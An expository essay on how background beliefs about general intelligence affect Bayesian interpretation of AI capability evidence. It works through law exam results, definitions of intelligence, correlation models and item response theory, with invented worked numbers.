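# How Assumptions About General Intelligence Affect the Reading of AI Capability Evidence

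## Why the same score can mean different things

Claims about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do rest largely on test results. Researchers count how many tasks in a set the system gets right, then draw a conclusion about tasks outside the set. How broad a conclusion they can draw depends on what they already believe about how abilities are related. People who pass a hard exam can usually do many other things well, and one common explanation is general intelligence, a shared capacity behind many separate skills. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have anything similar, so one may take a high score as strong evidence of broad ability while another takes the same score as weak evidence.

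Law exams are one example, since people and AI models now take the same ones. In spring 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final exams to o3, an OpenAI language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its grades ranged from B to A+. The professors repeated the exercise a year later with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (Blair-Stanek and Tobin, 2026) reported eight grades from B+ to A+.

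A student and GPT-5.5 can each get an A in the same law course without doing many of the tasks in legal work, such as interviewing a client, finding the law on a question that no professor has simplified first, negotiating, or noticing that the client's real problem is about tax. Most people would take the student's A as some evidence of how well the student would do these tasks. It is much less clear what to infer from the model's A, and the Maryland grades can't settle it because the professors graded only exam answers.

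### Performance and capability

A score measures how a person or system performed on a particular set of tasks under particular conditions. Capability is what the person or system can do across a range of tasks and conditions. Evaluators cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance, and that inference requires some account of what produced the score.

The explanation for a score can change what it shows about ability. o3's worst grade came in administrative law, where the Supreme Court had recently overruled *Chevron*, the precedent under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Blair-Stanek and Tobin attribute the grade to the fact that the overruling came after o3's training data ended. A student with the same grade would probably have had a poor grasp of the subject, whereas o3 had outdated information, which a search tool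 might fix.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, are inferences that depend on a theory of capability. Developers often present the scores as measurements, and hardly anyone states the theory. The usual one comes from the testing of people. It treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and assumes that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the test-taker's ability, so the average over enough questions approaches the true score. Jo and Wilson consider this assumption somewhat reasonable for people but false for current AI systems, whose answers shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the text around the prompt. Adding more questions in the same format doesn't remove these shifts.

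*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One can't estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem on the same exam from that average, even if the problem is known to be very easy, and the average poorly predicts its performance on other mathematical benchmarks.

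*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models did badly on the second stage of a Brazilian law exam, where candidates must argue a case, interpret statutes and follow the formal requirements of Brazilian practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in 2023, but *Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that a single pass gives little insight into how the model would handle real legal problems. OpenAI had also published no details of the training data, which outsiders would have needed to evaluate the pass. *Caveat Lector* still calls the result impressive because parts of the exam required memos on complicated facts. Newer models may well do better on both exams, but one would still need to argue that exam performance carries over to legal practice.

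### Bayes' rule

Probability theory can express that argument. Let G be the hypothesis that a test-taker can do the wider legal work. The *prior* is the probability an observer gives G before seeing the mark, and the *posterior* is the probability the observer gives G after taking the mark into account. The *likelihood* of a result under a hypothesis is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true, which people can confuse with the probability of the hypothesis itself. So P(pass | G) is the probability of a pass if the test-taker can do the wider work, and P(pass | not G) is the probability of a pass if it can't. Dividing the first by the second gives the *Bayes factor* of a pass.

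Bayes' rule connects these quantities. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1/9. The rule is then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } G \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)}$$

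or, in words, posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times prior odds. The derivation is short. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the definition of conditional probability gives P(G | pass) = P(G) × P(pass | G) / P(pass). The same holds for not G, and when one divides the first equation by its counterpart, P(pass) cancels.

### The law exam in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the student being able to do the wider work, and the same to the AI system. The observer thinks that either would pass with probability 0.9 if it could do that work. A student who can't do it would seldom pass, say with probability 0.03, but an AI system that can't do it might pass with probability 0.45, because it may have learnt from published questions. The Bayes factor of a pass is then 0.9/0.03 = 30 for the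 student and 0.9/0.45 = 2 for the system. Prior odds of 1 become posterior odds of 30 and 2, which are probabilities of 0.97 and 0.67.

Counting students and systems gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such students, 500 can do the wider work and 450 of those pass. Another 15 pass among the 500 who can't, so 450 of the 465 passes come from capable students. Of 1,000 such systems, 450 capable ones and 225 incapable ones pass, so a third of the passes are misleading.

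One theory of capability that Jo and Wilson survey defines a "slip" probability, the chance that a test-taker with the required skills gets a question wrong, and a "guess" probability, the chance that one without them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. If we apply these terms to the whole exam instead of single questions, the slip probability in the example is 0.1 for both the student and the machine, and only the guess probability differs. An exam that nearly every capable system passes can therefore still be poor evidence of capability if incapable systems often pass it too.

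An observer who is more sceptical about the AI system might start with a probability of 0.1 for G. The pass doubles the odds from 1/9 to 2/9, which raises the probability to 0.18, so G is still improbable even though the pass counted in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* shows the same pattern with a drug test. In a population where 3% use heroin, the test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. A positive result raises the probability that a randomly chosen person is a user from 0.03 to 0.227, more than a sevenfold increase, but that person is still probably not a user. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they mistake a large increase in probability for a high final probability.

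A better exam would move the sceptic. Suppose the professors write new questions that no system can have seen, and a pass has a Bayes factor of 30, as it did for the student. If the system takes only this exam and passes, the sceptic's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.77. If it passes this exam after passing the old one, the probability rises from 0.18 to 0.87.

| Case (invented numbers) | Prior | Bayes factor | Posterior |
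|---|---|---|---|
| Student, published exam | 0.5 | 30 | 0.97 |
| AI system, published exam | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| AI system, published exam, sceptical observer | 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| AI system, unseen exam only, sceptical observer | 0.1 | 30 | 0.77 |
| AI system, both exams, sceptical observer | 0.1 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 0.87 |

The last row multiplies two Bayes factors, which is valid only if the results are independent given whether G is true. That condition can fail badly. Suppose the 0.45 arose because half of the incapable systems have learnt from published questions and pass with probability 0.87, while the other half pass with probability 0.03. Five passes on five published exams would have a combined Bayes factor of 32 if they were independent. But a system that has learnt from one year's questions has probably learnt from the others too. If exposure is all or nothing, an incapable system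 passes all five with probability of about 0.25, against 0.59 for a capable one whose passes are independent. The combined Bayes factor is then about 2.4, only slightly more than the 2 for a single pass.

### Where background beliefs enter

An observer's background beliefs affect both the prior and the likelihoods in this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* illustrates this with a medical diagnosis. A disorder's prior depends partly on how common it is among similar patients. A white cell count bears on the diagnosis only if the observer has beliefs about how each possible disorder affects white cells, and those beliefs determine the likelihoods.

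With the law exam, the prior reflects what the observer thought about the system's wider legal ability before seeing the mark, perhaps from its record on other tasks or from a view about how such systems work. The likelihoods reflect how the observer thinks abilities are related in a test-taker of this type, and what else could have produced the score. Someone who thinks that exam answers and client work draw on a common capacity will find it improbable that a system hopeless with clients could write an A answer, and will set P(pass | not G) low. The value will be higher, even for an unseen exam, if the observer thinks a machine can have one skill without the other. The factor of 30 for the new exam was based on the assumption that, once leaked questions were ruled out, the machine was like the student. If an incapable system would pass the unseen exam with probability 0.3, the Bayes factor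 drops to 3, and the sceptic who sees only that exam ends at 0.25 instead of 0.77.

If the Bayes factor measures the weight of evidence, only the likelihoods affect that weight. A lower prior leaves the Bayes factor at 2. But people often judge evidence by how far it moved them, and on that measure the prior does matter. The same pass raises the undecided observer's probability by 0.17 and the sceptic's by 0.08. Philosophers have proposed measures of both kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. For AI results, the Bayes factor has the advantage of separating two complaints that are easily confused. "Before the exam, I doubted it could do legal work" concerns the prior, while "It could pass this exam without being able to do legal work" concerns the likelihoods. Only someone who holds the second view considers the exam weaker evidence.

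The same entry describes the view of the biostatistician Richard Royall, who wanted scientists to measure evidence by likelihoods alone because likelihoods are better known and more objective than priors. He has a good case for drug tests, because a laboratory can test non-users and count the false positives. But nobody has a group of AI systems that resemble GPT-5.5 and are known to lack the wider ability, so nobody can count how often such systems pass. "Not G" also covers several hypotheses, each with its own likelihood. They include memorised answers, a narrow knack for exams, and explanations that nobody has thought of yet. According to *Inductive Logic*, the likelihood of such a catch-all hypothesis can almost never be calculated. The 0.45 in the example is a judgement, and such judgements depend partly on the observer's beliefs about general intelligence.

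### Correct reasoning, different conclusions

Two people can therefore both reason correctly from the same result and still disagree. If they differ only in their priors, they will move in the same direction. The undecided observer rises to 0.67 and the sceptic to 0.18, since both apply a Bayes factor above 1. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) prove the general result that when two people agree on how probable the data would be under each of two hypotheses, no data can make one person more confident in a hypothesis and the other less.

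The same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions when a further factor affects the data and they hold different beliefs about that factor. Jern and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob glancing at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith has black and concludes that Jones is. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, uses the example of Carol, who scores 50 on an aptitude test at work. One manager knows that the maximum is 60 and thinks better of her, while another takes the 50 for a percentage and thinks worse of her. Neither manager has made an error of inference. With the law exam, the further factor could be whether the training data contained the questions. This would usually affect only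 how much a pass raises an observer's confidence in G, though an answer that closely matched a published model answer might lower it.

Only one of the two readings of Carol's score is correct, and a manager could find out which by looking up the scale. Likewise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people can't choose background assumptions just because they favour a preferred hypothesis, since the assumptions are themselves open to evidence. Some assumptions behind the law exam are easy to check in principle. For example, a developer could search its training data for the questions. It is much harder to check whether a system that writes A answers can usually do the rest of a lawyer's work. That depends on how abilities go together in that system, and experience with law students may be a poor guide.

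## What the assumption of general intelligence says

Someone who expects a law student with an A to be good with clients is relying on a belief about how abilities go together in people. "General intelligence" is the usual name for that belief, but the name covers at least four claims:

1. *Correlation.* Across a population, people who do better than average on one kind of mental test tend to do better than average on others.
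2. *Mechanism.* One underlying capacity produces that pattern.
3. *Breadth.* A particular system achieves many goals in many environments.
4. *Learning.* A particular system needs little practice to gain a new skill.

A claim on this list can be true when others are false. If everyone had the same mechanism to the same degree, it would produce no correlation, because correlations come from differences between people. A large collection of special-purpose programs could have breadth without a common mechanism. A young child may learn very quickly yet be unable to do most of what an adult does.

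### Correlation and mechanism

Good evidence supports the correlation claim, at least for people. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others that seemed unrelated. He proposed a general factor, *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that standard intelligence tests give stable results and predict academic performance well. It also describes a popular compromise between one ability and many, a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it. On this view, a person can have a high *g* and also an especially good musical sense.

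The correlation supports only a modest prediction about an untested task. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, and a person scores two standard deviations above the mean on one of them. If the relationship is linear, the best guess for the other test is one standard deviation above the mean, with a wide spread around it. This guess compares the person with other people, so it doesn't show whether they can do the task at all. Even among people who rank high, hardly anyone can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head. The guess also applies only to members of the population in which psychologists measured the correlation.

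Correlated test scores don't show what causes the correlation. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g with physical fitness. He expects that people's results in sprinting, marathon running, swimming and basketball throws would all correlate, which would give a "physical g". But fitness depends on many interacting factors in the body, not a single one.

Suppose each test score is the sum of ten independent skills that vary equally from person to person. If two tests share five of those skills, their scores correlate at 0.5. A set of tests in which every pair shares a few skills would therefore show a general factor, even if no skill were common to all the tests. Psychologists have long argued about this. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the debate to a controversy between Spearman and Godfrey Thomson, and finds little agreement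 since.

If a common mechanism exists, it supports a stronger prediction than the correlation alone, because it should help with every task that draws on it, including tasks nobody has tested. But we first need to know that the test-taker has the mechanism, and a good score is strong evidence of this only if the test is hard to pass without it.

### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, animals and machines. After surveying definitions by psychologists, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

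$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The terms are as follows:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get.
- $E$ is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
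- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a very short program can print it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

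In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent if it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. An agent that kept count of the heads and changed its guess when the coins seemed biased would also do well with other coins, so it would succeed in more environments.

The weights are needed because an infinite set of environments can't be averaged evenly. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters because it can change how agents rank.

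The formula has no term for how the agent works. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that capacities humans lack could have the same effect.

Breadth is an average, so it best predicts performance on a task drawn at random from the same range. Like DeepSeek-R1's average on the mathematics exam, it is much less informative about a particular task, and even less informative about one outside the range.

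Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators need only breadth. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, and contrast this with "realism", the view that performance on every task derives from a hidden quantity inside the model. They are right that evaluators can measure breadth without believing in the hidden quantity. They also point out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so evaluators should look at how success changes with difficulty.

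Their further argument against a hidden quantity is weaker because it assumes the point in dispute. They imagine engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo, and stipulate that no shared "athletic intelligence" could meet the demands of all three sports. Rejecting a hidden quantity also removes a reason to expect success on tasks unlike those already tested.

### Learning new skills

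Chollet thinks a measure of skill, even across many tasks, misses what matters about intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores a suitable action for each of a dense sample of situations in a video game. With enough data, the table could play any such game well, but it could handle almost nothing new.

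He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\text{value} \times \text{expected}\left(\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}\right)\right]$$

Here "value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task, and "skill" is the level the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also does well enough in the test, and it rises with how much the learner must add. Built-in knowledge is the relevant information the system starts with. Chollet calls this "priors", but he doesn't mean the prior probabilities in Bayes' rule. Experience includes only information that is both relevant to the task and new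 to the learner.

Suppose two learners both start with built-in knowledge of 0.2 and reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If the first needs 0.4 units of experience, its ratio of difficulty to information is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 1.0 units, its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first learner is twice as intelligent as the second on this task.

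The learning claim predicts how quickly a system will learn an untested task if it can practise. It predicts much less about the first attempt. It also applies only within a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet stresses that even human intelligence has a limited range. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest available methods at finding the longest route.

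### Realism and pluralism

Researchers also disagree about whether these definitions describe a single thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two positions. *Intelligence realism* holds that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Intelligence pluralism* holds that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that no common standard exists for ranking them.

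Realists and pluralists disagree about what desert ants show. An ant finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. In a forest, this method would work much worse than using landmarks. Realists can reply that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem of planning a path. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a category that observers impose on two different activities. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism: if every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

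Realism roughly extends the mechanism claim to every possible system and adds a ranking. One can accept the other claims without accepting realism. Oldenburg and colleagues cite both Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's work as examples of realism. The formula fits in one respect, because it combines performance across all environments into one number. But Legg and Hutter leave the mechanism open, and Chollet explicitly rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues do allow for mixed positions, such as believing in a universal process while testing each domain separately.

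Their most important claim for AI evaluation is that realists and pluralists read the same evidence in opposite ways. Scaling curves, for example, show how models improve as their size and training data increase. Realists see steady improvement on many tasks as a sign of growing general capacity. Pluralists think the models are matching more of the patterns in their data and that developers are getting better at optimising for their own benchmarks. When a model is bad at long-term planning, realists tend to see a missing component that more training or better engineering could supply, while pluralists see a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person.

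This is plausible, but Oldenburg and colleagues mostly illustrate it. They quote work that fits each position and provide a rubric for classifying researchers, but they don't survey researchers or apply the rubric to a systematic sample of papers. The two papers in their main example of opposite readings also can't have been interpreting the same results. The realist paper, Bubeck and colleagues' *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with broad cognitive ability at about human level. The pluralist paper, Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, appeared in 2021, before GPT-4's release.

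Even a well-matched pair would leave the direction of influence unclear. A researcher may have become a pluralist after seeing models fail in odd ways, so the evidence would have shaped the view of intelligence. Another may distrust the curves because test questions could have leaked into the training data, a concern a realist can share.

Some of the disagreement is also easier to settle than a dispute over rival conceptions of intelligence would be. Models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly at a certain size, and one explanation is that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. Researchers can test this by giving partial credit for the same answers. To test whether assumptions about intelligence affect how researchers read evidence, one could ask them what they think intelligence is, show them all the same results from an unfamiliar model, and see whether their earlier answers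 predict their interpretations.

### The case against a single scale

Ranking all intelligent systems requires something like a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this view of intelligence the linear model. It usually places narrow AI below people, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above it. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress, so someone who predicts an explosive rise in intelligence may still hold the linear model.

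Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human level" is a poor marker on such a scale because people revise it when machines reach a milestone, as they did with chess. They also argue that using it makes human strengths the standard, though people have tiny working memories and are slow at arithmetic.

The deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be a single thing that can be measured. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take sophisticated processing, but it isn't clear that the two belong on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Legg and Hutter, think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they conclude that there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them.

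In an invented example, system A scores 0.9 on verbal puzzles and 0.2 on visual tasks, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If puzzles get 80% of the weight, A scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.56. If they get 30%, B scores higher, 0.71 to 0.41. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so there is no single answer to which system is more intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have very uneven abilities. They call this *strange intelligence*, in contrast to the *familiar intelligence* of beings that think like us. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and within a single domain it may combine insight with errors that few people would make. Strangeness is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. Humans find octopuses stranger than dogs, and AI stranger than both. They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself disprove broad ability,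 and that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't establish it.

The best reply is that a general dimension can be useful without being perfect or unique. If A beats B on every task, every set of positive weights gives the same order. More often the results are mixed, and then the importance of the weights depends on how strongly the scores correlate. Suppose that every pair of tests in a large pool correlates at only 0.3. Two psychologists each pick ten tests, with none in common, and add up the scores. If the tests vary equally, the two totals correlate at

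$$\frac{10 \times 0.3}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.81$$

The psychologists would therefore rank people in much the same order, even though they chose entirely different tests. Either psychologist's total would also correlate at about 0.49 with a new test from the pool, compared with 0.3 for any single test. Such a general dimension would be real enough to help with prediction, but would leave most of the variation on the new test unexplained.

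But the reply depends on how strong the correlations are. If the pairs of tests correlated at 0.05, the two totals would correlate at only 0.34, and the choice of tests would matter a great deal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that the amount of information lost depends on how weak the correlations are. They agree with the psychologist Howard Gardner that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people, whereas Chollet treats positive correlations across all intelligence tests as a well-known fact. Those tests leave out abilities such as grasping objects, so part of this disagreement may be about which skills to count.

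Researchers can conclude little about AI systems from the human figures, so they have to measure how AI systems' own scores on different types of task correlate. If the correlations are positive, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against generalising from one type of task is too strong, because a good score on one type would be at least weak evidence of ability on others.

### Hard cases

A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, which is part of some human intelligence tests. This is consistent with the correlation claim, which covers only people, but it shows that a machine can do arithmetic without whatever mechanism people use. The calculator has almost no breadth and learns nothing, so it isn't generally intelligent under either the breadth claim or the learning claim, as most people would expect.

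In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI, wrote that psychologists knew chess to involve reasoning, planning, search, several kinds of learning, and complex processes of perception and memory. According to Chollet, many people at the time thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought, and researchers assumed that a program would need these general abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by relying heavily on searching through possible moves. Chollet says that neither the program nor what its builders had learned could be applied to much beyond similar board games. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

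Newell's description may have been right about people, but it was a mistake to infer that anything that plays chess well must play it as people do. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and Chollet argues that this is why we can take their skill as a sign of a wider ability to learn. Deep Blue did not need that wider ability, because its builders designed it to play chess.

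Critics had good reason to raise their standard for machine intelligence after Deep Blue showed that chess skill was possible without general ability. Some writers say that critics raise the standard whenever a machine succeeds. Later successes may be more informative than Deep Blue's, because a system that does many different things needs a different explanation from one that only plays chess.

Human savants are a harder case for the view that abilities always go together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe savant syndrome as a cognitive or developmental disability combined with extraordinary skill in at least one area. Some calendar savants can name the day of the week for any date across decades or centuries. The label is controversial, partly because of a stereotype that autistic people are savants. Many autistic people with exceptional skills have no significant cognitive deficit.

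The assumption that high ability in one area tends to go with high ability in others allows for exceptions. Even with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.8, some people will have very uneven abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that savants challenge the assumption, but savants would refute it only if such uneven profiles were common enough to cancel out the correlation in everyone else.

Savants are evidence against a strict version of the mechanism claim, which says that every outstanding performance needs an outstanding general capacity. They are consistent with the hierarchical view, which allows for specialised abilities alongside g. Because abilities can be specialised, if we know that someone is a calendar savant, we shouldn't infer much about their other abilities from their skill with dates, even though they are human.

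The last case is a language model with a high IQ score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2024 work in which language models scored above the human average on IQ tests. They deny that this establishes human-level AGI, and the way IQ works supports their view. An IQ score compares a person's result with those of a reference group of people. We can use it to infer the person's other abilities because psychologists have found that these correlate with IQ scores in that population. We can compare a model's answers with the same group's, but we can't assume the same correlations hold for the model.

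People who interpret IQ scores also assume that test-takers haven't practised. Chollet points out that developers can look at the puzzles, work out a solution and write it into a program, as one researcher did for geometric analogies in the 1960s. The program's score then reflects the developer's intelligence. A language model may instead have been trained on many similar puzzles. On Chollet's definition, we would need to know how much of that experience it used before we could judge how efficiently it learns.

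Unlike a calculator or Deep Blue, a language model can also translate, summarise and write code. These abilities are direct evidence of breadth, whether or not the model has taken an IQ test. An IQ score would add to that evidence if language models that do better on the test's puzzles also tend to do better on tasks that don't resemble those puzzles.

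## How the assumption enters the calculation

In the law exam example, the 0.45 chance that an incapable AI system would pass was a judgement. Such judgements depend especially on the *generality assumption*. This is the background belief that a reasoner's abilities rely on a common capacity, so that doing well on one task predicts doing well on others. A simple statistical model reduces this belief to one number, which makes its effect easy to calculate.

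### Two abilities and one correlation

Let A be the ability to write exam answers and B the ability to advise clients. Suppose that in some population both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that they jointly follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and that their correlation is $r$. One member of this population scores 2 on A, higher than about 98% of the others. If the test has no error, that test-taker's B has a normal distribution with a mean of $2r$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The chance that B is above average is

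$$P(B>0 \mid A=2) = \Phi\left(\frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a value.

| Correlation $r$ | Expected B | Standard deviation of B | Chance that B is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.996 |

An observer might assume that the correlation between this score and skill with clients is 0.8 for law students and 0 for machines. That observer will be almost certain that a student with this score is better than average with clients, but will learn nothing from the same score about the machine's skill with them.

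### What a second score adds

Most observers don't know $r$. Suppose one of them considers $r = 0.8$ and $r = 0$ equally likely. The score on A doesn't change those odds, because A has the same distribution whatever the correlation is. A score of 2 or even 5 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its Bayes factor is 1. In this model, a single score is therefore no evidence for or against the generality assumption.

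A score on B helps distinguish a correlation of 0.8 from a correlation of 0. If the test-taker scores 2 on both A and B, the B score is close to the 1.6 that a correlation of 0.8 predicts, but would be rare if the abilities were unrelated. Its probability density is 0.53 under a correlation of 0.8 and 0.054 under a correlation of 0, so it favours 0.8 by about 10 to 1. If the test-taker instead scores −1 on B, the score is more than four standard deviations below what a correlation of 0.8 predicts, and it favours 0 by over 4,000 to 1.

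An above-average second score can also count against generality. If a test-taker scores 2 on A and 0.5 on B, the result favours a correlation of 0 over one of 0.8 by nearly 3 to 1, because a correlation of 0.8 would predict a higher score on B. A score of about 0.8 on B would favour neither correlation.

These results matter for predicting a third ability, C. If every pair of abilities has the same correlation, the chance that an untested ability is above average is as follows.

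| Observer's belief about $r$ | After 2 on A | After 2 on A and 2 on B | After 2 on A and −1 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certain that it is 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Certain that it is 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.9995 | 0.80 |
| Even odds on 0 and 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

After the first score, the observer who is certain the correlation is 0.3 and the undecided observer make nearly the same prediction. They respond differently to the second score because the undecided observer also learns about the correlation from it. The observer who is certain the correlation is 0.8 can't learn about it. Even after the poor score on B, this observer gives C a 0.80 chance of being above average, though the scores look very unlike what a correlation of 0.8 would produce.

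Evaluators who want to test the generality assumption therefore need profiles, meaning one system's scores on different abilities. High marks on ten law exams are a poor substitute because the exams all measure much the same thing. A single profile is also weak evidence when the correlation is modest. If the two candidate correlations are 0.3 and 0, scores of 2 and 2 favour 0.3 by only 2.6 to 1, and scores of 2 and −1 favour 0 by only 2.4 to 1.

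### What the correlation model leaves out

Every test has some error, which weakens the evidence from a surprising profile. Suppose ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each set of scores and noise for the rest. A correlation of 0.8 between the abilities then produces a correlation of only 0.64 between the scores. Scores of 2 and −1 are now 38 times as likely if the abilities are unrelated than if they are correlated, instead of 4,000 times. The larger number came mostly from assuming perfect tests and exactly normal tails, so it is best to treat it only as "strong evidence".

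The model also takes for granted that the score on A reflects ability A, which is doubtful if the exam questions have leaked.

Choosing the population that sets the mean is harder. A law student's score of 2 is relative to other law students, but an AI system's score could be relative to people or to other AI systems. If it is relative to people, the human value of $r$ may not apply, for the same reason as with IQ scores. If it is relative to other systems, the mean changes with every release, so a system that scores 2 this year may be average next year without having changed.

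The choice of population can also change the correlation. Suppose half the systems in a population are old and half are new. Within each group, abilities A and B are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the old systems average −1 on both abilities and the new ones average 1. The correlation in the combined population is 0.5. A high score on A predicts a high score on B only because it suggests that the system is new. Someone choosing between two new systems would learn nothing about B from their scores on A.

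### Tasks of different difficulty

The correlation model treats each test as one number, although failing an easy question usually says more about ability than failing a hard one. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, captures this by placing test-takers and questions on the same scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

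A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Suppose we want to know whether a system has an ability of 2 or 0. The weight of a result as evidence depends on the difficulty of the task.

| Result | Probability if ability is 2 | Probability if ability is 0 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a task of difficulty −2 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 6.6 to 1 for the lower ability |
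| Fails a task of difficulty 3 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower ability |
| Passes a task of difficulty −2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 1.1 to 1 for the higher ability |
| Passes a task of difficulty 3 | 0.269 | 0.047 | 5.7 to 1 for the higher ability |

This matches common sense about exams, and people may use something like it informally when they judge each other.

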